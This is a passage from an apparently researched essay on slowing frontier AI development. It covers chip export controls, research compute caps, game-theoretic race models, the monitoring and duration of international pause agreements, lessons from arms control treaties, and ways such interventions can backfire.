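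The day before Nvidia's announcement, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on overseas data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, and data centres must check their customers more strictly. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". His remark suggests that foreign data centres had been supplying compute that Chinese companies could not easily replace, although he has reasons to complain about any restriction.

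American officials disagree about how strict to be. The order included an unusual note that the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted it, and the treasury secretary had recently accused the Commerce Department of delaying tougher controls. Developers in China have less reason to invest in alternatives if they expect the rules to loosen again, and a reason to stockpile if they expect them to tighten.

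The compute that the controls have denied to China equals what Chinese companies would have bought without restrictions, minus what they bought legally, smuggled and rented. Only the legal purchases appear in company accounts. Counting only banned sales would overstate the loss, because Chinese companies met some of their demand by renting compute in foreign data centres.

### What China's lag can show

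The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. At the current pace of progress, even a severe shortage of compute would produce a lag of only months, so the controls could have had a substantial effect even though the lead is small. Figures from Ho and colleagues give a rough conversion from compute to time. With equally good algorithms, a developer with half the leader's training compute would be 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.12 units, behind, which is about 2.5 months at 0.55 units a year. A developer with a tenth of the compute would be 8.4 months behind, or between six and ten months using the lowest and highest values of *k*.

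By the same calculation, China's lag of four to eight months would be expected if it had a third to a ninth of the leader's compute. The lag is equally consistent with controls that slow China a lot and controls that slow it very little, because China could also be behind for other reasons, such as a later start, less money or fewer experienced researchers.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's output, makes the lag an even poorer measure of how much chip limits slow development. The AI Futures Project thinks that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to match OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. Epoch AI considers this less surprising if efficiency improves severalfold each year and DeepSeek used distillation. If Chinese developers mostly rely on American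 models and algorithms, the lag could stay about the same whether they had many chips or few.

To attribute the lag to the controls, an analyst would need to estimate where Chinese developers would be without them. Comparing the lag before and after 2022 isn't enough, because AI changed so much in those years for other reasons. The analyst could compare Chinese developers with developers elsewhere that are also behind but can buy any chip they can afford. If both groups fell behind at the same rate after 2022, the controls would explain little of the lag. The November rule allows another comparison. If the controls matter, Chinese companies that relied on foreign data centres should fall further behind those that mostly used chips in China. The effect would take months to appear, because the companies can finish models already in training and keep using the chips they own.

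Even a good estimate of the lag would miss part of the effect. A chip shortage could leave China with a model nearly as good as the American ones but far fewer copies of it running.

### Closing the ways around a cap

Domestic caps face similar evasion problems, which some proposals try to anticipate. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof proposes limiting the total compute that each company may use for research in a year. A limit on final training runs alone would not restrict most of the experiments that produce better algorithms, because those runs make up only about 10% of research compute, though that figure comes from one company in one year.

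The proposal adds a tax that rises as a company approaches the limit, and a separate cap on the largest training runs. This cap is meant to stop a company from spending its whole research allowance on one enormous model. It also guards against false accounting, since a large training run is harder to disguise than many small experiments.

| Way around a limit | Proposed answer | Remaining weakness |
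|---|---|---|
| Smuggling chips | A registry that tracks each chip from factory to data centre | Smugglers can fake labels, so inspectors must check the chips themselves |
| Renting chips abroad | Export licences and checks on data centres' customers | Customers can hide who they are or move to countries outside the rule |
| Reporting research as customer service | Auditors inside companies | Some uses, such as making training data, are hard to classify |
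| Splitting one company into several | Adding up the compute of related companies | Ownership may be hard to trace |
| Using better algorithms | A cap on research compute, and regular cuts to the training ceiling | Researchers elsewhere keep publishing new methods |

The proposed answers are strongest where a regulator can count something physical. A company knows how much compute it owns and must keep careful records to run its business, so an auditor can subtract the compute that demonstrably served customers and ask how the company used the rest. This check works much less well for a country that hides its data centres. MIRI has also examined whether developers could evade an international restriction by spreading secret training across many sites, each too small to attract attention.

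Monitoring the leading companies, however closely, doesn't stop them from getting ideas from outside. felipecalerof concedes that a limit on each company may therefore be too weak, and that the whole field might need a limit. The proposed caps would also restrict only the companies with the most compute, which would let the others catch up.

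## Whether rivals undo one actor's restraint

How much rivals undo one developer's restraint depends on how far behind they are. If one developer stops and an equally advanced competitor continues, the most capable systems arrive as soon as they would have anyway. If the nearest competitor is a year behind, stopping can delay those systems by up to a year. In an essay on restraint, Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". A developer that holds back after its lead is gone drops out of the race, and the danger then comes from whoever is still in it.

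Rivals may slow down too, depending on what they expect to gain from being first and what they think the others will do.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side does best by racing if the other races and holding back if the other holds back. Restraint needs enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, while in a stag hunt it may need only enough confidence that the other side will hold back too.

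Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. If your country builds it and the rival doesn't, the risk of extinction is 50%. If the rival builds it first, the risk is 60%. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between one your country leads and one the rival leads. If the rival is certain to rush, you have a strong reason to rush too, because coming first means a lower risk and a better outcome if people survive. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%.

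Whether that is worth it to a country depends on how bad it thinks a rival-led world would be. The table combines Carlsmith's risks with invented values. A world led by your country is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a shared order is worth the midpoint between a world your country leads and one the rival leads. If both countries race, each has an even chance of building advanced AI first.

| What happens | Value to you if a rival-led world is worth 0.5 | Value to you if it is worth 0 |
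|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Only you race | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the rival races | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The first column of values describes a stag hunt, because holding back is better if the rival holds back (0.675 against 0.5) and racing is better if the rival races (0.35 against 0.2). The second describes a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the rival does. On these assumptions, a country does best to hold back when its rival does if it values a world led by the rival at more than about 11% of a world it leads itself.

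Even in the stag hunt, holding back is risky. With the values in the first column, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling here, since a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

If two racing projects are more dangerous than one, racing may not be worthwhile even against a rival that races. For example, if the risk of extinction is 80% when both race, racing would be worth 0.15 in the first column, less than the 0.2 from letting the rival race alone.

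These calculations assume that both governments believe the risks are real. A government that doesn't believe this will race regardless of what its rival does and, as Carlsmith points out, wouldn't even want an agreement that slowed everyone down.

### Companies that can watch one another

Formal models of AI races go back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that extra teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about other teams' capabilities can also increase it. Each team decides only once how careful to be, so it can cut corners in response to a close rival but can't slow down later in return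 for the rival's restraint.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can change their development speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is below full speed. Disaster cannot happen while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both companies' profits, and the hazard may rise as the company moves further above the threshold. Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate, β, with its rival's.

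The companies can pace themselves by advancing together along the threshold. This avoids the danger but gives up the extra profit from going faster. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of an endless race as a single effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make the race worth the same. If it is below

(1 − *g*)(α − β),

racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only situation in which neither company would gain by changing its plan. Here 1 − *g* is how much faster than the threshold a racing company moves, and α − β is how much profit grows when both advance together. A company can always secure at least the profits of a joint race by racing itself, and below this limit those profits are worth more than permanent pacing. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, there are three possibilities.

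| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The middle range resembles a stag hunt. Both companies would prefer that both pace, but neither gains by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

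The threat of future racing can sustain pacing in this range. Each company keeps to the threshold as long as the other does, and if either departs from it, both race forever. The threat is credible because a company's best response to a racing rival is to race too. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient companies all make pacing easier to sustain.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and a company that cheats can build a lead during that time without its rival seeing it. In the middle range, pacing fails if this delay is too long, because the cheating company gains more from the lead than it loses from the later punishment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Information has the opposite effect here from the one Armstrong and colleagues found,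 because companies can use it to respond to cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate which range real companies are in. The companies in their model agree on where the safety threshold lies, but OpenAI and its competitors may not. On the other hand, the modeled companies care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also cared about the people it would harm, they would be more willing to pace.

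### The prize for being first

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) extends his model of the takeoff period to three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each month of head start improves a company's chance of winning. Each company chooses once what share of its compute to put into capability research. Gan compares these choices with a common rule that sets the same share for all three companies to maximise their joint payoff.

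| | Share for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that delays by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Under the common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%, which is the monthly cost of waiting for their profits. A racing company requires a reduction of at least 8.3%. Each company counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, since the rest falls on its two competitors, so even without a prize it would require three times as much, or 0.75%. The remaining 7.5 percentage points come from the prize, because a company that slows down alone gives its competitors a better chance of winning, while an equal slowdown by all three leaves everyone's chances unchanged.

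These numbers do not measure how strong competition is, because Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's example and then chose the strength of competition that would make three companies race at that speed. The gap between 18 and 69 months depends on the assumption that companies race that fast for these reasons, and is not evidence that they do. In the fitted model, a year's head start over two level competitors raises a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 55%. Gan does not estimate that figure from data, but comparing market shares after early and late releases could test it.

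Competition also explains less of the difference in risk if the danger is smaller. Gan removes the prize and the shared danger from the model in both possible orders and averages the results. The prize then accounts for 65% of the difference when a full-speed takeoff period has a 75% risk, but only 44% when it has a 25% risk.

One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cut its research share to 0.06%, the risk would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three. The other two would slow down somewhat, from 50% to 35%, rather than speed up to fill the gap. The risk would stay high mainly because two thirds of the original risk came from them. If they didn't slow down at all, the risk would be 61%.

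In this model, the White House Accord leaves the race unchanged because it has no speed limit, so a company gains as much as before from arriving early. Its audits could still push companies to do more safety research. If all three companies raised their safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the risk would fall to 53.6%. It would fall further, but the companies would respond to the lower danger by putting 75% of their compute into capability research.

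Gan also concludes that a voluntary promise on speed would not hold, since any company could gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh find that such a promise would sometimes hold. The results differ mainly because the companies in Gan's model choose their speed once, so none can respond to a broken promise by speeding up later. Voluntary pacing therefore looks more plausible if companies can see what is being developed in one another's laboratories and respond within weeks than if they learn about a new model when it goes on sale.

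In Gan's model, the race would end if every company immediately published everything it learned about improving capability. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and selectively, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

### When the rival is abroad

A common rule for American companies would not bind Chinese ones. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower is six months behind the leader and continues at full speed. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying. Let *u* be the ratio of progress from copying to progress from the follower's own research. With constant research speed, and a follower that kept pace until the leader stopped,

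catch-up time / original lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

A ratio of 2 means that *u* is about 3.9, so copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy and has to rely more on its own slower research. The 80% figure follows from the AI Futures Project's guesses about China's lag and catch-up time, and nobody has measured it.

One country's restraint can still reduce the risk in Gan's scenario, where a race between two countries has an 80% risk of catastrophe. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research, the risk falls to 29%. Both figures assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one completes the takeoff period, for instance because it uses its AI to defend against the other's. If the follower's development instead runs to completion, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

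The compute cap described at the start, which leaves 5% of compute for capability research, has a similar effect. It cuts the risk from 80% to 41% on the first assumption, and from 99% to 86% on the second. The leader stays ahead at 5%, but would lose its lead under a much stricter cap. The 0.06% share that was best for three companies without a foreign rival would let the follower overtake after about 13.6 months.

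Some domestic rules even raise the global risk, although they make the leader's own development safer.

| Rule in the leading country | Risk from the leader alone | Global risk with the follower racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 65% | 97% |
| Lag on models used for AI research | 68% | 87% |

The ceiling and the lag delay the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff period. This gives the follower time to catch up, so two countries end up running very dangerous systems instead of one. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. The compute cap avoids most of this problem because it spreads its delay more evenly.

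A country can also gain time by slowing its rival. Halving the rate at which the follower copies lengthens catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If the leader uses the extra months to pause for longer, the global risk falls by 11.2 points. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might do, lengthens catch-up time to 13.3 months and lowers the risk by 4.8 points. Slowing a rival conflicts with wanting companies to publish their research, because publication helps a foreign follower copy.

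### How long two countries could keep an agreement

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other. Gan's scenario gives each government invented values. In it, a joint 24-month pause with safety research lowers the global risk to 7%, as long as the first country to finish ends the danger from both. But each country could do even better by advancing in secret.

| What the two countries do | Value to one government |
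|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other never responds | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring helps because a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme, which leaves the cheat with 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the chance of timely discovery, *p*, is high enough that

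1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5,

or about 32%. Suppose inspectors discover a secret programme at a rate of *m* per month, and the follower needs *w* months to catch up. The chance that they find it in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. The shorter the catch-up time, the more intensive the monitoring has to be.

In Gan's model, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and a joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race. Neither government will therefore accept *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. But *m* must also be at least 0.383 divided by the number of months the follower needs to catch up. Both conditions can hold only if the follower needs at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

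During the pause, the time a secret programme would need to catch up shrinks, even though the gap in capability stays the same. Both countries keep adding chips, so a programme that starts later can move faster. This is why Gan says that agreements work only for a limited time.

| Months since the pause began | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Cost if monitoring is half as expensive |
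|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.90 |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 at month 18.9, after which a voluntary agreement is no longer worthwhile. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. A government that needs two months to restart its programme after discovering cheating can sustain the agreement only until month 10.9. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and checking that they do, extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable.

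A leader has less time before a close rival catches up. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the original cost. This favors negotiating while one country is clearly ahead, although the weaker country may then fear that the agreement will make its position permanent.

The dates depend heavily on the invented values and on the assumption that a temporary lead is decisive. In one of Gan's simulations, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still completes the takeoff period first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating. At the agreement's minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring deters cheating by making it a bad bet, so it offers much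 less protection against a government that misjudges the odds.

The threat to restart must also be credible. The values above assume a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, but the risk is 80% in Gan's main scenario. At 80%, a government that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, and a rival that knew this could cheat safely. The threat would work only after 6.1 months of safety research had made the race survivable enough, and monitoring would become too expensive at month 10.4. Fear of catastrophe therefore makes an agreement more attractive but can weaken the threat that enforces it.

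### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed proposal for such an agreement. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and researchers work in the open. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

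*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed. This is partly why the plan does not make its pause permanent.

Five years is far longer than the periods in Gan's example. If his equations are extended to a pause that long, the follower's catch-up time falls to just over a month by the end. Monitoring would then have to cost about a sixth of his original figure, and a government would have to detect cheating and restart within about five weeks. On these assumptions, Plan A fails the test by a wide margin.

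But the calculation treats the follower's entire national programme as the secret project, which would be very hard to hide. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports Plan A's claim that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. If a secret project had only 1% of the compute that Gan gives the follower, its own research would run a tenth as fast. Even if it copied ideas at the usual rate, it would need more than eight months to catch up at any date early enough for it to do so before the restart. That is longer than the critical window of 6.89 months, so Plan A would pass at Gan's original monitoring cost. Both results are rough, partly because Gan's pause begins with much weaker AI than Plan A's, but they suggest that the number of undeclared chips matters more to a five-year pause than the number of declared ones.

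A country could also break the agreement openly by taking over its own declared data centres. Plan A is meant to deprive it of the chips it has added since the deal. Either each country would hold switches that could destroy the other's new chips, or the countries would build their new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If this worked, the growing stock of chips would no longer shorten the catch-up time. But a government would have to trust its rival not to use the switches in an unrelated crisis.

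Better algorithms could undermine the limit on secret projects, because a hidden data centre might then need far fewer chips. Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, but it also keeps research public. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted to ban researchers from sharing advances and have American and Chinese officials oversee each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then know about any highly efficient algorithm, and each could use it secretly.

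*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from MIRI, would restrict both AI training and some research. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the FLOP used in training and track chips to verify compliance. People would keep access to current AI applications. Chip tracking can help verify the training limits, but verifying the research restrictions would require other evidence.

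Plan A estimates that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If so, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a government a reason to stay in the agreement as its leaders and relative power change. He adds that the countries would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. He also says that, by Plan A's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet.

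### What earlier treaties achieved

The best statistical evidence on arms control concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Few members have built such weapons, but this may be because countries that didn't want them were the most willing to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used governments' records on other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments, and adjusted for that when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which suggests that the treaty itself had an effect.

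Some countries escaped that effect. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty also requires less of the most powerful countries than an AI pause would. It lets five nuclear powers keep their weapons, at least for the time being, and mainly restrains countries that have none, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the countries leading in AI first.

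The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 required the leading powers to give up biological weapons, but it had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. The United States had suspected a violation for years but could not prove it.

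Gan's model predicts this for an agreement without monitoring, since a country can advance secretly at little risk. The United States could tolerate the uncertainty partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that thought a secret AI project might give its rival permanent control would have more reason to abandon an AI agreement on suspicion alone. Frontier AI also currently needs much more visible equipment than biological research does, so a treaty limiting large data centres should be easier to verify.

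The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most successful of these agreements. Nearly every country took part. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and richer members later paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. The economist Scott Barrett, whose work Gan cites, argues that environmental treaties succeed when their terms give countries their own reasons to join and comply.

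Some producers still violated the ban on CFC-11. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the chemical had been rising for several years. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Instruments can detect CFC-11 in the air far from the factory that released it, but a secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. Companies could also replace the banned chemicals at a tolerable cost, while the most capable AI may have no such substitute.

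An AI agreement could borrow the protocol's trade terms more easily than its detection method. Countries that make advanced chips could sell them only to members that accept inspections, which would give other countries a reason to join. This would work best while few countries can make such chips, and less well against a large country that can supply its own.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness that reassures one side can expose the other to attack. Gan's monitoring cost includes only the resources that inspections consume, not this risk. If the same data centres are used to train AI and plan military operations, a government might refuse even effective inspections that consume few resources.

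## How an intervention can raise the risk

An intervention fails if it leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, and backfires if it raises that risk. A treaty fails if no country obeys it and they all know this. It may backfire if one country stops developing advanced AI because it wrongly believes its rival has stopped.

If failure would only waste the effort spent, a campaign can be worthwhile even if it probably won't work. Suppose a campaign for a treaty has a 10% chance of lowering the risk by 2 percentage points and otherwise does nothing. On average, it lowers the risk by 0.2 points. Now suppose a campaign for a quick domestic ban has a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 2 points but a 40% chance of raising it by 3. This campaign is more likely to help than to harm, but on average it raises the risk by 0.2 points, and extra money would make the result worse.

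An intervention can raise the risk directly by delaying AI development. Domestic rules can raise global risk by letting a foreign rival catch up, and a late pause prolongs exposure to the most dangerous models. An intervention can also backfire because of how developers, investors and voters respond to it.

### Safety work that speeds up capability

The longest-running dispute over whether an intervention backfired concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of a model's outputs to train it to produce more of the kinds they prefer. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a first step towards supervising AI whose work people can't easily evaluate. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release.

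In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) argues that the research did more good than harm. He says researchers had to fix the basic problems before they could study harder ones, and that more ambitious methods use the same technical ingredients. He also thinks others would have adopted RLHF anyway, and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days.

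Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. In the comments on Christiano's post, he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and compared ChatGPT's effect to $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

The evidence doesn't settle how much RLHF contributed. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3 on answers that reviewers rated highly and a later version with RLHF. Christiano considered the difference between them modest, but OpenAI may also have changed the underlying data. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot became hostile to some users. Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable, but he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained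 Bing.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared figures. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano found that plausible, and estimated that advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka still thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as typical AI investment, because more of it went towards advanced AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

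Another commenter argued that RLHF research could not have helped, because it made no difference if others would have done it anyway and sped up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that having a method sooner matters even if someone would eventually have found it, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

As a rough estimate from Gan's model, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of later hazard at his fitted safety yield, so losing one week leaves that hazard about 2% higher and losing four weeks about 8% higher. RLHF research would reduce risk overall only if it lowered later hazard by more than the lost time raised it. Christiano thinks a lost week matters less than this, because few people were working on AI safety in 2018. But if dangerous systems arrive a week early, the lost week may be the last one before they appear, when far more people are working on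 safety.

### Warnings that recruit builders

Fear of AI also helped create some of the companies that build it. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email later became public through a lawsuit. They and others announced OpenAI that December. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI a few years later, partly because they wanted a company more focused on safety. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI, with helping DeepMind get funding and playing an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but his 2015 email also shows that he was partly motivated by fear of what others would build.

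This is good evidence that warnings influenced who built AI. To show that they also sped it up, a historian would have to estimate when other companies would have built similar systems if nobody had founded OpenAI or Anthropic, how many companies would now be competing, and how much safety research they would be doing.

Some of the main technical advances didn't depend on safety concerns. Google researchers invented the transformer while working on language, and Christiano says the pre-training method that Alec Radford introduced at OpenAI didn't depend on safety concerns either. But those concerns had helped to create OpenAI. Google also chose at first not to scale up language models aggressively, so without OpenAI the field might have moved more slowly for a time. If the price of compute determines the period in which a breakthrough can happen, as Dafoe argues, OpenAI probably sped up the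 field by a few years at most. Even a one-year speedup would be as long as the delay that many campaigners now hope to achieve.

However, OpenAI and Anthropic have done much of the safety research described so far, and Anthropic published the framework that other developers followed. Without them, another company might have reached the same capabilities later with weaker protections. The founders' own justification also depends on what would have happened without their companies. If rivals would have built equally capable AI just as soon, a more careful company could improve the outcome while adding little risk. If rivals would have taken much longer, founding the company helped cause the danger it was supposed to reduce.

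### What builds up during a pause

A pause can create an overhang, a stock of unused chips and ideas that allows faster progress afterwards. The table shows a hypothetical case in which developers pause for 12 months, then advance at twice their usual speed until they catch up.

| Arrival without a pause | Arrival after a pause, usual speed | Arrival after a pause, double speed | Delay that remains at double speed |
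|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 15 | 9 months |
| Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Month 18 | Month 30 | Month 21 | 3 months |
| Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 24 | None |

If the dangerous systems are a year away, half of the delay remains. If they are two years away, the pause gains no time and may do harm, because researchers spend twelve months with weak models and then only twelve months with all the stronger ones, instead of twenty-four months of steady progress. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen with models that are close to dangerous. If he is right, researchers in the two-year case would know less when the dangerous systems arrived than they would have without the pause.

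In Gan's model, rushing to catch up after an early pause lowers the risk unless speed makes each step much more dangerous.

Christiano worries about a gradual version of the same problem, in which safety researchers avoid work that makes AI useful, so people underestimate what AI can do and then invest suddenly when they find out. He would rather see the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because developers would have less room to scale up abruptly. He considers ChatGPT an example, since language models had improved faster than public attention to them had grown, and investment followed when people noticed.

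City Journal's *Should We Pause AI* points out that a pause in training new models would not prevent considerable social disruption, because programmers had not come close to exploiting the full potential of the models that already existed.

Governments could reduce an overhang by limiting chip production during the pause, though researchers would still have new ideas. They could also limit the speed of development after the pause ends. Carlsmith prefers safety standards that apply again at each new level of capability, and thinks it misleading to picture one long pause followed by an unrestricted race. No frontier developer has yet restarted after a pause of many months, so nobody knows how fast one would catch up.

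### Power, lost ground and backlash

Bostrom favours a short pause in many of his scenarios, but he warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, also supports restraint but worries most that it could concentrate power.

Regulation within one country need not concentrate control over AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could approve models without controlling them. Rival countries, however, have no regulator that they both trust. To judge whether the next American model is safe, an international body might need to know its most valuable technical secrets. American officials would fear that staff working for China would leak them, which could speed up any secret project that received them. Governments could solve this by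 giving all frontier development to one joint project, or by letting one country impose the rules on everyone else. Either solution would give a small group of people control over the most powerful AI.

A long pause increases the risk from secret projects, because better algorithms let smaller projects catch up. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Catching up might take longer if the pause also slowed algorithmic progress, or less time if automated research sped it up. To rule out such projects, governments would have to monitor researchers as well as data centres, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance this would require frightening in itself.

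The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons, a mild historical case of restraint that favours those already ahead. Unrestrained AI development could also concentrate power, in a company or government that gets far ahead. A slower pace might give legislatures and courts time to set limits on how anyone uses AI. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date, but he doesn't claim to know whether restraint would concentrate power more than a race would.

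Restraint can also give rivals an advantage, as Japan's restraint on guns had done by the time Perry's ships arrived. Carlsmith worries that an authoritarian country could use a lead in AI to gain lasting military and economic dominance. He thinks people worried about AI safety often dismiss this too quickly, because they think extinction would be far worse or doubt that anyone could control superintelligence. An agreement that held every country at its current level would avoid the problem in principle, but in practice the leading country would probably lose some of its advantage, especially if it had to share its methods to get new models approved.

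Backlash is easier to observe. After the fight over California's SB 1047, opponents of AI regulation organised on a larger scale. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million. It named Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. But the industry had financial reasons to resist regulation whatever campaigners did, and California still passed SB 53 a year after the veto of SB 1047, though the earlier defeat may have made the new law weaker. A costly rule that prevented no visible harm could provoke a stronger reaction and leave voters less willing to act when the evidence of danger improved.

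### When safer systems lead to bolder use

People sometimes respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) cites a 1975 study in which drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. Evidence from NASCAR races seems especially strong. RLHF might have a similar effect if it makes companies comfortable releasing models they would otherwise have held back.

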